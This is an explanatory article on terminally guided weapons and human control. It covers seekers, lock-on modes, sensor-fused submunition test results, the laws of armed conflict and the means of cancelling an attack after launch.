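# Human control and the option to cancel an attack in terminally guided weapons

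## What terminally guided weapons are and what the law of war asks of those who fire them

A terminally guided weapon corrects its course in the last part of its flight, either with a sensor that it carries or by following an outside signal such as a laser spot. Examples include heat-seeking and radar-homing missiles, homing torpedoes, laser-guided bombs and sensor-fused submunitions. A shell or bomb releases these submunitions, which are small weapons, over an area, and they fire when a sensor detects a matching vehicle below. Many long-range missiles cover most of the distance by other means, such as an inertial system that tracks the missile's own movement, and switch to a more precise sensor near the end because such sensors work over only a few kilometres. In *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, Scharre and Horowitz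 (2015) trace the technique to the Zaunkönig, a German torpedo of the Second World War that ran straight for 400 metres and then steered towards the noise of a ship's propeller.

Armed forces value these weapons for their accuracy, but a crew often cannot call one back after firing it. Nobody could call back an arrow or an artillery shell either, and Scharre and Horowitz point out that people could redirect or abort a projectile in flight only once precision weapons had communications links. Now that such links exist, lawyers, governments and military planners disagree about whether a weapon without one is acceptable.

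### One attack, from decision to impact

In this invented example, a missile crew is 30 kilometres from a road junction that a ridge hides from them. A reconnaissance drone shows an enemy armoured personnel carrier halted at the junction, with nobody else near it. The crew's commander studies the pictures, judges the carrier a lawful target and orders the crew to fire one missile.

At launch the missile has not detected anything, because its seeker, the sensor and processor that detect and follow a target, does not have a range of 30 kilometres. The missile carries only the carrier's last known position and a target profile, meaning the pattern of heat, shape or radar return that it treats as a target. Engineers call this lock-on after launch, as opposed to lock-on before launch, in which the seeker acquires the target while the missile is still on the launcher.

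The missile flies for 100 seconds at 300 metres a second, and for most of that time it is heading for a point on the map while the scene there changes. A carrier that drives off at launch at 10 metres a second will be a kilometre away when the missile arrives. A bus that was 1.5 kilometres from the junction at launch, outside the drone's picture, will reach the junction at the moment of impact if it travels at 15 metres a second. The drone operator notices the bus after 60 seconds, when it is 600 metres from the junction and 40 seconds remain before impact. With a radio link the crew might turn the missile away, but this missile has no link.

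The seeker switches on 15 seconds before impact, 4.5 kilometres out. It scans its search area, the ground the sensor can cover from there, and the missile homes on whatever fits the target profile. By now the bus is in that area too. The missile may home on the bus by mistake, or it may hit the carrier, as the commander intended, with the bus alongside. Different legal rules cover the two outcomes.

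Real flights can be much longer. Scharre and Horowitz write that the HARM, an American missile that homes on radars, takes about four and a half minutes to fly its full range of 90 kilometres. A cruise missile can be in the air for several hours. They write that on such flights the people who fire may have no up-to-date view of the target just before impact, and that they decide based on what the target is and how likely civilians are to be near it.

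### Who picks the target, and who can stop the weapon

Writers usually describe the human role in an attack in terms of a loop. A human is in the loop when a person decides on each target, and on the loop when the weapon selects and attacks targets itself while a person supervises and can intervene. When nobody can intervene, the human is out of the loop. The US Department of Defense calls nearly the same categories semi-autonomous, operator-supervised autonomous and autonomous. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, an article in the online law and security journal Just Security, complains that people use all these terms interchangeably. It also reports that a 2026 White House memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update its directive on autonomous weapons.

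Part of the confusion arises because the labels describe both who picks the target and whether anyone can stop the weapon after launch. The table shows the two separately.

| | Someone can stop or divert it after launch | Nobody can stop it after launch |
|---|---|---|
| **A person picks the individual target** | A bomb that its crew steers onto the target | A missile that locks on before launch and then flies without a link |
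| **The weapon's sensor picks the individual target** | A supervised air-defence system | A sensor-fused submunition |

A sensor "picks" a target only in the sense that a reading matches a stored pattern. The table has four cells but there are only three "loop" labels, so "in the loop" covers the whole top row. Scharre and Horowitz place "fire and forget" missiles there because a person chose what to hit, which is sound reasoning about who picked the target. But someone who hears that a human is in the loop may well imagine a person who can cancel the attack until the end, and nobody can do that with a fire-and-forget missile.

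Air defence has the opposite arrangement. Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries that had or were developing systems such as the American Aegis, which protects ships, and the land-based Patriot. In their supervised modes, these systems fire on incoming missiles and aircraft by pre-set rules, because an attack may leave a human operator too little time to approve each shot. The operators can halt the system, but perhaps only after it has fired on something it should have spared. "Can stop" in the lower left cell is therefore a weaker safeguard than in the upper left cell, where the crew controls a single bomb.

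The sensor-fused submunition's place in the table is disputed. The International Committee of the Red Cross position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* lists sensor-fused munitions among autonomous weapons already in use. Scharre and Horowitz count the same kind of weapon as one whose targets a person has chosen. They argue that it flies too briefly to search several kilometres of country, so it is useless unless the crew releases it over a group of vehicles they already know about. Both descriptions fit, because the crew chooses the column of tanks and each submunition's sensor determines which tank it fires at. The table classifies weapons by how the individual target is chosen, so this one belongs in the lower row.

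US policy treats a person's selection of a group of targets as a human choice. The Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), requires the group to be a discrete one, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, rather than every tank of a given model. It also classes lock-on-after-launch missiles as semi-autonomous, provided their users rely on tactics and procedures that make it as likely as possible that the search area holds only the chosen targets when the seeker switches on. The missile in the example meets that condition at launch but no longer meets it 85 seconds later, because of the bus. Just Security describes a harder case, in which a swarm of drones is sent against a tank formation that reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier. The tanks scatter before the drones arrive, and the directive does not make clear whether the drones may then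 hunt for them one by one. When a weapon locks on after launch, the crew's choice of target therefore holds only while conditions in the search area match what they expected.

### What the law requires

The rules on attacks in international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict, apply to every kind of weapon. The main text is Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. These rules impose duties on people, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) insists that commanders and combatants cannot leave the legal judgement to a machine.

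Article 49 defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence", so an air-defence crew that shoots down an aircraft is carrying out an attack, just as the missile crew is. The definition does not settle when an attack begins and ends, which matters because each new attack needs its own legal assessment. *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (Bruun, Bo and Goussac 2023), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, reports conflicting answers. The United States has argued that firing a weapon once may be only part of an attack, and that merely activating a weapon may not be an attack at all, while some of the legal experts at the institute's workshop held that every shot is an attack. In the ICRC's view, an attack with an autonomous weapon begins when a person activates it. If launch likewise begins the missile crew's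 attack and impact ends it, the attack is still under way when the drone operator notices the bus.

The rule of distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. The personnel carrier qualifies by its nature. A bus qualifies only while soldiers are using it to reach the front. In cases of doubt, the Protocol requires attackers to presume that an object normally devoted to civilian purposes is civilian. It also prohibits indiscriminate attacks, which include any attack with a weapon that its user cannot direct at a specific military objective. Bruun and colleagues found disagreement over how specific that objective has to be. Some argue that a class of targets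 is enough, others that a weapon which works from target profiles must have one particular target. The crew that fired at one known carrier would probably meet the stricter standard, but a user of sensor-fused submunitions might not.

The proportionality rule applies when the target is lawful but civilians are near it. It forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker may expect would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. If the missile hits the carrier and kills passengers on the bus, their deaths do not by themselves make the launch unlawful, because the test is what the commander could reasonably expect when he gave the order. He may still be at fault, since the ICRC holds that harm counts if it was reasonably foreseeable, and a bus is foreseeable on a road with a regular service.

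Article 57 sets out the steps an attacker must take to apply these principles. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, and refrain from launching a disproportionate attack. They must warn civilians whom the attack may affect, unless circumstances do not permit it, and where several targets offer a similar advantage they must choose the one that endangers civilians least. "Feasible" means practicable given the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. The commander in the example can do all of this before launch, but he must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive, and this may happen while the missile is in the air. The ICRC's 1987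 commentary on the Protocol, which Bruun and colleagues quote, calls for "even greater caution" from attackers who have no direct view of the target because of distance or darkness.

Long before anyone fires a new weapon, Article 36 requires the state developing or acquiring it to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The ICRC adds that a modification that changes how the weapon functions calls for a new review. At the design stage, engineers can still decide whether a missile will have a data link, and a reviewer can object if it has none.

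Additional Protocol I binds the states that have ratified it. The United States signed it but never ratified it. Customary law still binds American forces, because it arises from the general practice of states and applies whether or not a state has joined a treaty. The ICRC's study of customary law includes distinction, proportionality and all the precautions listed above, among them the duty to cancel or suspend an attack. That list is the ICRC's own statement of custom, but the United States does not deny that precautions are owed. In the international talks on autonomous weapons, it has described how its chain of command carries them out. The Department of Defense's own policy, rather than Article 36, requires legal reviews of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

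### The question in dispute

None of these rules explicitly requires that users be able to stop a weapon. A new treaty might, but it is some way off. In November 2026 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts particular kinds of arms, ended a conference in Geneva by agreeing to "elaborate" a possible accord on lethal autonomous weapons by 2028, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). They left open whether the accord would be binding. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported that the ICRC regretted that outcome. The ICRC's own proposal for a binding instrument would require human supervision and timely means of intervention, or self-destruction where necessary. But it would leave out many terminally guided weapons, since the ICRC does not count a weapon as autonomous merely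 because it locks on by itself to a target that a person has already defined.

The existing rules, chiefly Article 57, determine whether the people who fire the missile in the example must be able to stop it afterwards. Bruun and colleagues report that a number of states read its precautions as requiring human involvement in real time, and that Germany is among those that do not.

One view is that a human decision at launch is enough, because a person who has chosen a lawful target with proper care has exercised the control the law requires. A second is that a human must be able to stop the attack, because a crew with no means of cancelling cannot fulfil its duty to cancel. A third, which draws on the ICRC's position, treats a cancel option as one control among several, alongside limits on targets, area, duration and the presence of civilians.

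## How homing missiles and sensor-fused submunitions select a target

The Zaunkönig (Wren) torpedo, which German submarines began firing in 1943, is a simple example of how a homing weapon finds its target. The submarine's captain chose a ship, estimated its course and aimed the torpedo to meet it. After running straight for 400 metres, the torpedo steered by two hydrophones, or underwater microphones. It turned towards the side where the propeller noise was louder, and when both sides were equally loud the ship was dead ahead.

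This mechanism could not distinguish the ship the captain had chosen from any other ship. Allied escorts soon began to tow noisemakers that drew the torpedo away. Scharre and Horowitz still regard the Wren as only a small step beyond an arrow or a stone, because captains fired it at a ship, not into an empty sea in the hope that it would find something, and the hydrophones corrected their aim. That reasoning holds as long as no other loud propeller is within range of the hydrophones. Seekers have since become much better at telling one kind of object from another, but the crew still has to make sure that nothing else nearby will match the target.

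### Weapons that go to a place and weapons that go to a signature

Some guided weapons do not sense their target. A satellite-guided bomb calculates its position from satellite signals and steers towards the coordinates that the crew entered. Many cruise missiles compare the height of the ground beneath them with a stored map, and submarine-launched ballistic missiles can navigate by the stars. Scharre and Horowitz distinguish these weapons, which go to a location, from weapons that go to an object with a particular signature, meaning the heat, noise or radio energy that it gives off or reflects.

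A satellite-guided bomb aimed at the road junction in the earlier example would hit the junction even if a bus had replaced the personnel carrier, so anyone who knew what would be there on impact would know what the bomb would hit. Armed forces want missiles that home on a signature because they can follow the carrier down the road, but what such a missile hits depends on what else in the area produces a similar reading. The missile in the example uses both methods, flying to a place and then homing on a signature.

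A laser-guided bomb technically follows a signature, because its seeker homes on a spot of reflected laser light. But a soldier or an aircrew puts the spot there, so Scharre and Horowitz list these bombs with the weapons that go to a location.

### From detection to detonation

Seekers differ in what they measure, and so in what can mislead them.

| Seeker | What it measures | What counts as a match | What can mislead it |
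|---|---|---|---|
| Heat (infrared) | Heat from an engine, exhaust or hull | A hot spot or, in newer seekers, a heat image of the right shape | Flares, fires, other vehicles with warm engines |
| Active radar | Echoes of the missile's own radar pulses | An echo of the right size or speed | Clouds of metal strips, decoys, other ships or aircraft |
| Anti-radar | Transmissions from an enemy radar | A signal that resembles one on a stored list | Another radar with a similar signal |
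| Sound | Propeller and machinery noise, or sonar echoes | Noise of the right kind and strength | Towed noisemakers, other ships |
| Laser | Light reflected from a spot that someone is marking | The right wavelength and pulse code | Reflections from smoke or a nearby surface |

Homing missiles and sensor-fused submunitions go through roughly the same steps, starting with detection, which requires the target to stand out from its surroundings. A heat seeker can easily detect a jet engine against a cold sky, but a parked tank on sun-warmed ground is hard to detect. Passive seekers only receive signals, as the Wren's hydrophones did, while active seekers send out a signal and measure what comes back. Some newer weapons carry two or more kinds of sensor, so a decoy has to match several readings at once.

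The processor then compares the reading with the target profile. Early heat seekers needed only a hot spot, so a flare could count as a match. Later designs also compare shape, or the balance of heat at two wavelengths, because a flare burns hotter than an engine. The comparison produces something like a score, and the reading counts as a match if the score is above a threshold. With a stricter threshold, the weapon homes on fewer things that are not tanks, but it also passes over a tank under a camouflage net. Engineers and planners set the threshold long before a crew fires the weapon.

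If several objects match the target description, the processor may select the one with the strongest signal, the one nearest the middle of its view, the one nearest the position where the crew expected the target, or the type ranked highest on a list, depending on the design. Each rule is a proxy for the crew's intention and can select an object they did not intend to attack. For example, a rule that favours the largest radar echo would select a container ship over the frigate beside it.

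Once the processor has selected a match, it begins tracking and ignores readings outside a small window around the match. The missile steers to keep the bearing to the target constant, which puts it on a collision course. The seeker can lose its target behind a building or a cloud of decoys. Some weapons then search again and may select a different object.

A contact fuse detonates a homing missile's warhead when the missile strikes its target. A proximity fuse detonates it when the missile passes close enough, which is useful against fast aircraft. A sensor-fused submunition fires a metal slug down at its target from the air almost as soon as it detects a match.

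### Lock-on before and after launch

In lock-on before launch, the seeker detects and compares possible targets and chooses one before the crew fires the weapon. A soldier with a Javelin anti-tank missile looks at a heat image, places a frame around one vehicle and fires only after the seeker has locked on to it, so he can first check the seeker's match against what he sees. He cannot be certain that the seeker will keep tracking that vehicle, or that the vehicle will still be a lawful target when the missile arrives. The target must also be within the seeker's range and line of sight, which often puts the crew within range of the target's weapons.

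With lock-on after launch, the seeker goes through all the steps without anyone checking them. Scharre and Horowitz describe an air battle beyond visual range, in which the pilot has not seen the enemy aircraft, either directly or in an image. He decides whether to fire based on radar data, altitude, speed and the absence of a friendly identification signal. If he fires in lock-on-after-launch mode, the missile has only a position and a target profile to go by, as in the earlier example. The pilot relies on the timing and position of his shot to keep other aircraft out of the seeker's view when it switches on.

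Scharre and Horowitz treat a homing missile's target as chosen by a human because the seeker looks at a small area for a short time. They contrast this with loitering munitions, which fly a search pattern over a wide area until they find a match. The Israeli Harpy, which searches for radars, was the only such weapon they found in service in 2015. The United States had fielded a loitering anti-ship missile in the 1980s and withdrawn it in the 1990s, and it never deployed two later designs, one for use against tanks and one against radars. A Harpy and a homing missile may match signals by much the same method, but the difference that matters for human control is how much ground the seeker covers, and for how long, before it finds a match.

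### The search-area problem

If a missile takes 80 seconds to reach the place where a crew last saw an enemy vehicle, a vehicle moving at 15 metres a second can travel 1.2 kilometres before it arrives. If the crew does not know which way the vehicle went, it could be anywhere within 1.2 kilometres of that place, an area of about 4.5 square kilometres. A seeker that examines only 1 square kilometre around the old position covers a circle with a radius of about 560 metres, which a vehicle driving straight away from the centre would leave in under 40 seconds.

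The crew could use a missile with a larger search area, but a larger area is likelier to contain something else that matches. Suppose that other matching vehicles are scattered at random, with an average of *d* in each square kilometre. The number of them in a search area of *A* square kilometres then follows the Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counting independent random events, and the chance of at least one is

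1 − e^(−dA)

where e is about 2.718. With one such vehicle for every two square kilometres (*d* = 0.5) and a search area of 1 square kilometre, the chance is 1 − e^(−0.5), or about 39%. If the intended vehicle has driven away, that is the chance that the missile will find a target nobody chose.

Even if the intended vehicle is still there, the missile may strike another. If the seeker picked one match at random, the missile would strike the intended vehicle with probability (1 − e^(−dA)) / dA, which is the average of one divided by the number of matches present. The table gives both figures for *d* = 0.5.

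| Search area | Chance of at least one other match | Chance of hitting the intended vehicle, if it is there |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07 km² | 3% | 98% |
| 1 km² | 39% | 79% |
| 4.5 km² | 90% | 40% |

The area a vehicle can reach grows with the square of the flight time. Halving the flight to 40 seconds cuts this area from 4.5 square kilometres to 1.1, and the chance that it contains another match from 90% to 43%. A crew can also use a smaller search area if it has seen which way the vehicle is heading and aims ahead of it, or if it sends the missile a new position over a data link.

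The value of *d* depends on the target profile as well as the landscape, since only objects that match the profile count towards it. A profile that includes any warm vehicle gives a high *d* on a main road, while one that includes only tanks might give a value close to zero. The formula's weakest assumption is that vehicles are scattered at random, because real vehicles follow roads and travel in groups. The vehicle nearest a tank is often another tank, so a weapon that selects the wrong vehicle may still hit a lawful target. But a carrier halted on a busy road has buses and lorries much closer to it than an average over the whole district would suggest.

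### How a sensor-fused submunition works

Designers of sensor-fused submunitions keep the search area very small and release several submunitions at once. The American SADARM (Sense and Destroy Armor) is among the best documented, thanks to official test reports. *Sense and Destroy Armor Munition Is Not Ready for Low-Rate Production* (1993), a review by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes how it works.

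A howitzer fires a 155-millimetre shell, which releases two submunitions over the target area. A first parachute slows each submunition and stops the spin it got from the shell. A second steadies it as it falls and makes it rotate at a constant rate. A small radar measures the distance to the ground, and at a set height an infrared telescope unfolds. As the submunition falls and turns, its sensors sweep the ground in a shrinking spiral that starts about 150 metres across. When the radar, the infrared sensor or both detect a target, the processor sends a firing signal. An explosive charge then shapes a metal plate into a slug and drives it fast enough to pierce the thin armour on top of a vehicle. If the sensors find nothing, the submunition should destroy itself near or on the ground. Each submunition falls at about 17 metres a second, so the last 150 metres take roughly nine seconds.

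The CBU-97, an American bomb built by Textron, carries many more warheads. Its casing splits open in the air and releases ten submunitions, which descend on parachutes about 30 metres apart. Each one then drops its parachute, fires a small rocket that stops its fall and sets it spinning, and throws out four disc-shaped warheads called Skeets. A Skeet's laser measures height to detect the raised outline of a vehicle, and its infrared sensor detects a warm engine. The Skeet fires when the two readings together fit the target profile. The 40 Skeets scan an area of about 460 by 150 metres, or 0.07 square kilometres (the first row of the table above). A Skeet that finds no target should explode about 15 metres up, and if that fails, a timer disables it.

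The Swedish-French BONUS and the German SMArt 155 are artillery shells that, like SADARM, carry two submunitions each. A BONUS submunition comes down on small wings, spinning 900 times a minute, and compares its infrared and laser measurements with a library of vehicles that the crew can program before firing. A SMArt 155 submunition comes down on a parachute and measures its height with radar instead of a laser.

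The crew selects only a position and a type of vehicle. According to the US Army Third Infantry Division's after-action report on the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the division's radars located Iraqi guns by tracking incoming shells back to the point they came from, and officers checked the position against imagery before anyone fired. The Army accepted such a radar fix as positive identification of a target, but the Air Force's instructions for the campaign did not. Such a fix is good evidence that a gun fired from a place, but it does not show what else is parked there when the submunitions arrive.

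### What tests and combat have shown

In 1992 the US Army fired 46 SADARM submunitions to measure their reliability, and only seven worked fully. After working on the faults, the Army began a series of 36 shells in June 1993, requiring 24 hits from 72 submunitions for success. It stopped after 21 shells. Of the 42 submunitions they carried, GAO reports, nine hit a target, eight missed by less than 10 feet (about 3 metres), and six missed by more than 20 feet. Another 12 destroyed themselves on the ground, and seven were duds. The Army had arranged the targets so that each submunition would have two or three in view and should have fired, so about half of the failures were failures to fire. The Army's investigators blamed collisions between submunitions, parachutes that did not open properly, and electrical and sensor faults.

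Results then improved. *Sense and Destroy Armor (SADARM)*, an entry in the 1998 annual report of the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, gives 11 hits for a test in 1994. The official figure is 13 shells fired, and therefore 26 submunitions. Some accounts instead count 13 submunitions, which would make the hit rate 85%.

| Test | Submunitions | Hits | Hit rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
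| June 1993 | 42 | 9 | 21% | GAO |
| 1994, at about 15 km | 26 | 11 | 42% | DOT&E |
| Spring 1996, at 18 km | 18 | 8 | 44% | DOT&E |

Aerojet, the manufacturer, announced a better result from another series of tests, held over three days one January. According to Inside Defense's *SADARM successful army reliability tests*, the company claimed 16 hits from 12 shells, which would be two-thirds of the submunitions.

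Engineers ran most of these trials under favourable conditions, but in August 1998 soldiers fired SADARM as they would in war. They fired 120 shells from 19.4 kilometres at a realistic array of vehicles protected by countermeasures such as nets and earth banks. The weapon did not destroy the required number, and DOT&E judged it "not operationally effective". One cause was that the soldiers used wind measurements taken near their guns, and some submunitions drifted away from the vehicles. The earlier tests had used measurements from the target area, which troops in combat would not have. The Army required 80% of submunitions to work properly, but only 73% did at 15 kilometres and 44% at 18 kilometres. In a test the year before, one shell fell six kilometres short without releasing its submunitions, which would have searched ground that no one had examined.

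The Army used SADARM in combat in Iraq in 2003. The Third Infantry Division called it "more lethal than originally thought" but gave no figures. Other accounts credit 108 shells, each carrying two submunitions, with hitting 48 vehicles. That is between one in five and one in four submunitions, close to the hit rate in the failed test of 1993. The two rates are not strictly comparable because nobody recorded how many submunitions in Iraq had a vehicle beneath them. The Army ended the programme after about 800 shells.

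Less public information is available about the other weapons. According to GAO's *Munitions Procurement* (1991), four months before the planned decision on producing the CBU-97, the Air Force had successfully completed 33 of 38 development tests but only 11 of 30 operational ones. American aircraft first dropped the bomb in combat in Iraq in 2003. French gunners first used BONUS in combat in Iraq in December 2018. By the French account, four shells destroyed a convoy of eight Islamic State vehicles, which would mean that all eight submunitions hit. In Ukraine, where both BONUS and SMArt 155 are in service, five BONUS shells reportedly knocked out three Russian tanks in two minutes. Armies publicise successes like these and seldom mention shells that found no target, so these accounts show what the weapons can do but not how often they succeed.

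None of these figures measures how often a submunition fires at the wrong thing. The test arrays that DOT&E describes consisted of real military vehicles, simulators and countermeasures, with other armoured vehicles around them. A hit on any of them would have been a hit on a military target. A test of false matches would also need tractors, buses and lorries with warm engines on the range.

### Why the ban on cluster munitions excludes some of these weapons

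The Convention on Cluster Munitions, a treaty of 2008, prohibits weapons that scatter small explosive submunitions. Governments adopted it because such weapons hit everything across a wide area and leave duds that kill people later. GAO noted that at least 25 American military personnel had died from handling unexploded American munitions during the 1991 Gulf War. Article 2 of the convention excludes weapons that avoid both dangers, and a weapon qualifies only if it meets all five criteria:

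- it contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions;
- each submunition weighs more than four kilograms;
- each submunition is designed to detect and engage a single target object;
- each submunition has an electronic self-destruction mechanism;
- each submunition has an electronic self-deactivating feature, which makes it harmless if it fails to explode.

BONUS and SMArt 155 carry two heavy submunitions per shell and meet the criteria, so France and Germany could join the convention and keep them. The CBU-97 fails the first criterion, which requires fewer than ten submunitions, because it contains exactly ten, or 40 if one counts the Skeets. Its published dud rate is below 1%, compared with the 17% that SADARM recorded in June 1993, but a weapon must meet every criterion. In 2015 Human Rights Watch criticised the Saudi-led coalition for using the bomb in Yemen. Textron stopped making it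 the following year, citing low demand and the controversy over cluster munitions. The United States has not joined the convention, and its army has bought BONUS.

A submunition meets the third criterion if it is designed to look for one object and fire only at that object. The object need not be the one the crew had in mind, and the criterion does not require a low proportion of false matches. The convention's drafters were concerned with area effects and duds, so the exclusion is weak evidence about whether the crew has enough control over what the weapon hits.

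### What a seeker cannot detect

A target profile describes a physical object, but whether an attack is lawful depends largely on people and what they are doing. Additional Protocol I forbids attacks on people who clearly express an intention to surrender, but a vehicle's radar echo and engine temperature don't change when its crew raises a white flag. During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi soldiers on Faylaka Island surrendered to an American reconnaissance drone by waving white cloth at it. They could do so only because sailors were watching the pictures it sent back.

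A seeker cannot detect who is using a vehicle. The CBU-97's target profile covers lorries and other support vehicles as well as tanks, and an army lorry and a farmer's lorry can have similar outlines and equally warm engines. Armoured vehicles can also be protected from attack. Several armies use the hull of the M113 troop carrier as an ambulance, which the law protects, but neither radar nor an ordinary heat sensor is built to read the red cross painted on its side. A tank may also have been abandoned, with its engine still warm and civilians stripping it for parts. In all of these cases, the seeker may be working exactly as designed.

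The seeker has a profile for the vehicle but none for people nearby, so their presence will not stop the weapon from firing. Accuracy reduces the danger to them but does not remove it. When SADARM submunitions missed in 1993, eight slugs struck within about 3 metres of the target and six struck more than 6 metres away. People standing beside a vehicle would be in danger at these distances.

### Seekers that use trained image recognition

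In newer weapons, software trained on pictures does much of the comparison. Engineers show a neural network, a program that adjusts itself to fit examples, many thousands of labelled images of tanks, lorries and other objects. The network learns to assign a score to each label for new pictures. A seeker with this software can use a cheap camera and can separate types of vehicle that look alike to a simple heat sensor. It is also harder to check than a Skeet, whose firing rule an engineer can state, because nobody can read a network's rule from its millions of internal settings. Its performance may also drop in snow, smoke or terrain that the training pictures did not include.

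Armed forces use this software in two ways. In the more cautious one, a drone operator selects a vehicle on a video screen, and the software follows it for the last few hundred metres, even if jamming cuts the radio link. A person has picked the individual target, much as the soldier with the Javelin does. Auterion, a drone software company, announced in July 2025 that it would send 33,000 guidance kits of this type to Ukraine under a Pentagon contract. In the other use, the software also finds the target. Ukraine's military intelligence service said in June 2025 that a new Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets by itself, though the claim comes from one side in the war.

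When software searches for the target, the share of its matches that are correct depends on the mix of vehicles in the area the crew chooses. A hypothetical seeker might recognise 95% of tanks and mistake 2% of other vehicles for tanks. In a column of eight tanks and two civilian lorries, it would produce on average 7.6 correct matches and 0.04 false ones, so more than 99% of its matches would be tanks. On a road with one tank among 49 civilian vehicles, it would produce on average 0.95 correct matches and 0.98 false ones, so a match would be slightly more likely to be a civilian vehicle than the tank.

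## How an attack can be cancelled after launch

A cancel option is any means of stopping, diverting or disarming a weapon after launch. When a seeker mistakes another vehicle for its target, a person can correct the error only if they notice it in time and the weapon has a cancel option that still works. Some cancel options use a wire or laser beam and others a radio or satellite link, but many weapons have none.

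### Redirecting a cruise missile

The Tomahawk is an American cruise missile that ships and submarines fire at targets on land. Early versions flew to a target loaded before launch, and nobody could change it in flight. The Block IV version, in service since 2004, has a two-way satellite link. According to *Tomahawk*, a fact sheet from the US Navy's aviation command (NAVAIR), controllers can redirect a Block IV in flight to any of 15 alternate targets stored on board, or to any other point for which they have GPS coordinates. The missile can also circle over an area until a target appears.

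The Tomahawk has a range of 1,600 kilometres, according to the U.S. Navy's *Tomahawk Cruise Missile* (2021). At 250 metres a second, a typical speed for such a missile, a flight of that length takes about an hour and three quarters, and controllers can call off the attack for almost all of that time. The Navy's fact sheet lists no abort command, but a controller can get much the same result by redirecting the missile to an empty stretch of desert or sea. The missile still comes down with a warhead of about 450 kilograms, so it helps to choose the site in advance.

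The missile's own camera is of limited use for deciding whether to cancel. Defense Update, a trade publication, describes photos of the target reaching the command centre seconds before the strike, which is usually too late to act on them. To learn earlier that a bus has pulled up at the target, for example, controllers need another source, such as a drone overhead, and someone has to pass the drone operator's warning to the people who can send the cancel order.

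### Approving a strike over video

A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a camera and a warhead that can wait at its target before crashing into it. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) catalogues 24 types that at least 16 states have acquired. Manufacturers advertise most of them as keeping a human in the loop, meaning the operator watches video over a two-way link, approves each strike and can "wave off" the munition if the situation changes.

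The Israeli Harop is one of the best-documented weapons whose attack can be cancelled after launch. Its operator chooses the area where it will circle, can move it elsewhere during the flight, and inspects the target on video before approving an attack. The operator can also break off the attack and try again with the same munition.

The timeline below is an invented example. The munition cruises at 100 kilometres an hour and dives at 50 metres a second.

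| Minutes and seconds | What happens | What the operator can do |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | The crew launches the munition towards an area 20 km away | Change the route or the area |
| 12:00 | The munition arrives and begins to circle | Move the camera, or send the munition elsewhere |
| 17:00 | An armoured vehicle appears and the software draws a frame around it | Zoom in, or reject the target |
| 18:30 | The operator describes the vehicle to the commander, who authorises a strike | Approve the attack, or keep watching |
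| 19:00 | The operator approves, and the munition dives from 2 km away | Wave off |
| 19:20 | Two people walk out of a house beside the vehicle, with 1 km left | Wave off, after which the munition climbs and circles again |
| 19:35 | 250 m left | Too late to respond to anything new |
| 19:40 | Impact | |

Until minute 19 the attack needs action by the operator to proceed, and after that it proceeds unless the operator cancels it. The label "in the loop" covers the whole flight, but the operator acts as a supervisor for the last 40 seconds.

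Much of what outsiders know about these controls comes from the companies that sell the weapons. *Loitering munitions* (Bode and Watts, 2023), an article on the ICRC's law blog, discusses the case of the Kargu-2, a Turkish munition. Its maker, STM, advertised "both autonomous and manual modes". In 2021 a United Nations panel appeared to describe Kargu-2s attacking fighters in Libya without supervision, and STM replied that an operator carries out every mission. If a munition has both modes, the option to cancel may depend on a setting that nobody outside the unit can check.

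### Supervising a system that fires by itself

A human on the loop has a different task. Suppose an air-defence battery is in supervised automatic mode when its radar detects an object 60 kilometres away, flying towards the base at 600 metres a second. It will arrive in 100 seconds. The operator's screen shows a symbol with the object's speed, height and heading, but no image of it. After ten seconds the computer labels the object a hostile missile, because it fits rules people set beforehand, and displays a launch time 30 seconds ahead.

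The operator can hold fire during those 30 seconds. She might check whether the object is answering identification signals, whether its route matches a friendly flight plan, or whether a neighbouring battery has a better track. If she does nothing, an interceptor launches at the 40-second mark. Some systems also let her destroy the interceptor in flight, which might give her another 20 seconds at these speeds.

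Defences against shorter-range threats leave no such interval. A rocket fired from 5 kilometres away at 500 metres a second arrives in ten seconds. The protection systems on some armoured vehicles, which shoot down anti-tank rockets, may have less than a second to respond. Their crews can only switch the system off before or after it fires. Scharre and Horowitz add that the operators can also override the hardware directly if the software malfunctions or someone hacks it, because they are in the same place as the weapon, which protects people from the next shot.

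Approving an attack and supervising one both require a picture of the target, a communications link, time and authority, but at different moments. An operator who must approve a strike needs a picture good enough to identify one vehicle, and if the picture or link fails before approval, the munition does not attack. A supervisor may have only a radar track, and the system may keep firing if her screen freezes. The operator can take as long as the munition can stay in the air, which leaves time to ask a commander. A supervisor with 30 seconds needs the authority to hold fire on her own judgement, because a telephone call would use up most of that time.

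### Laser spots and wires

Whoever is holding the laser spot on the target for a laser-guided bomb can cancel the attack by moving the spot to an empty field. The bomb steers after it, as far as it can. An object that accelerates sideways at a constant rate *a* for a time *t* moves

½ × a × t²

from its original path. If a bomb can manage 20 metres per second squared, about twice the acceleration of gravity, five seconds are enough to shift the impact by 250 metres. Two seconds give only 40 metres, which may still be within range of the fragments. Switching the laser off is a worse choice, because without a spot the bomb continues on roughly its last course and lands somewhere near the target.

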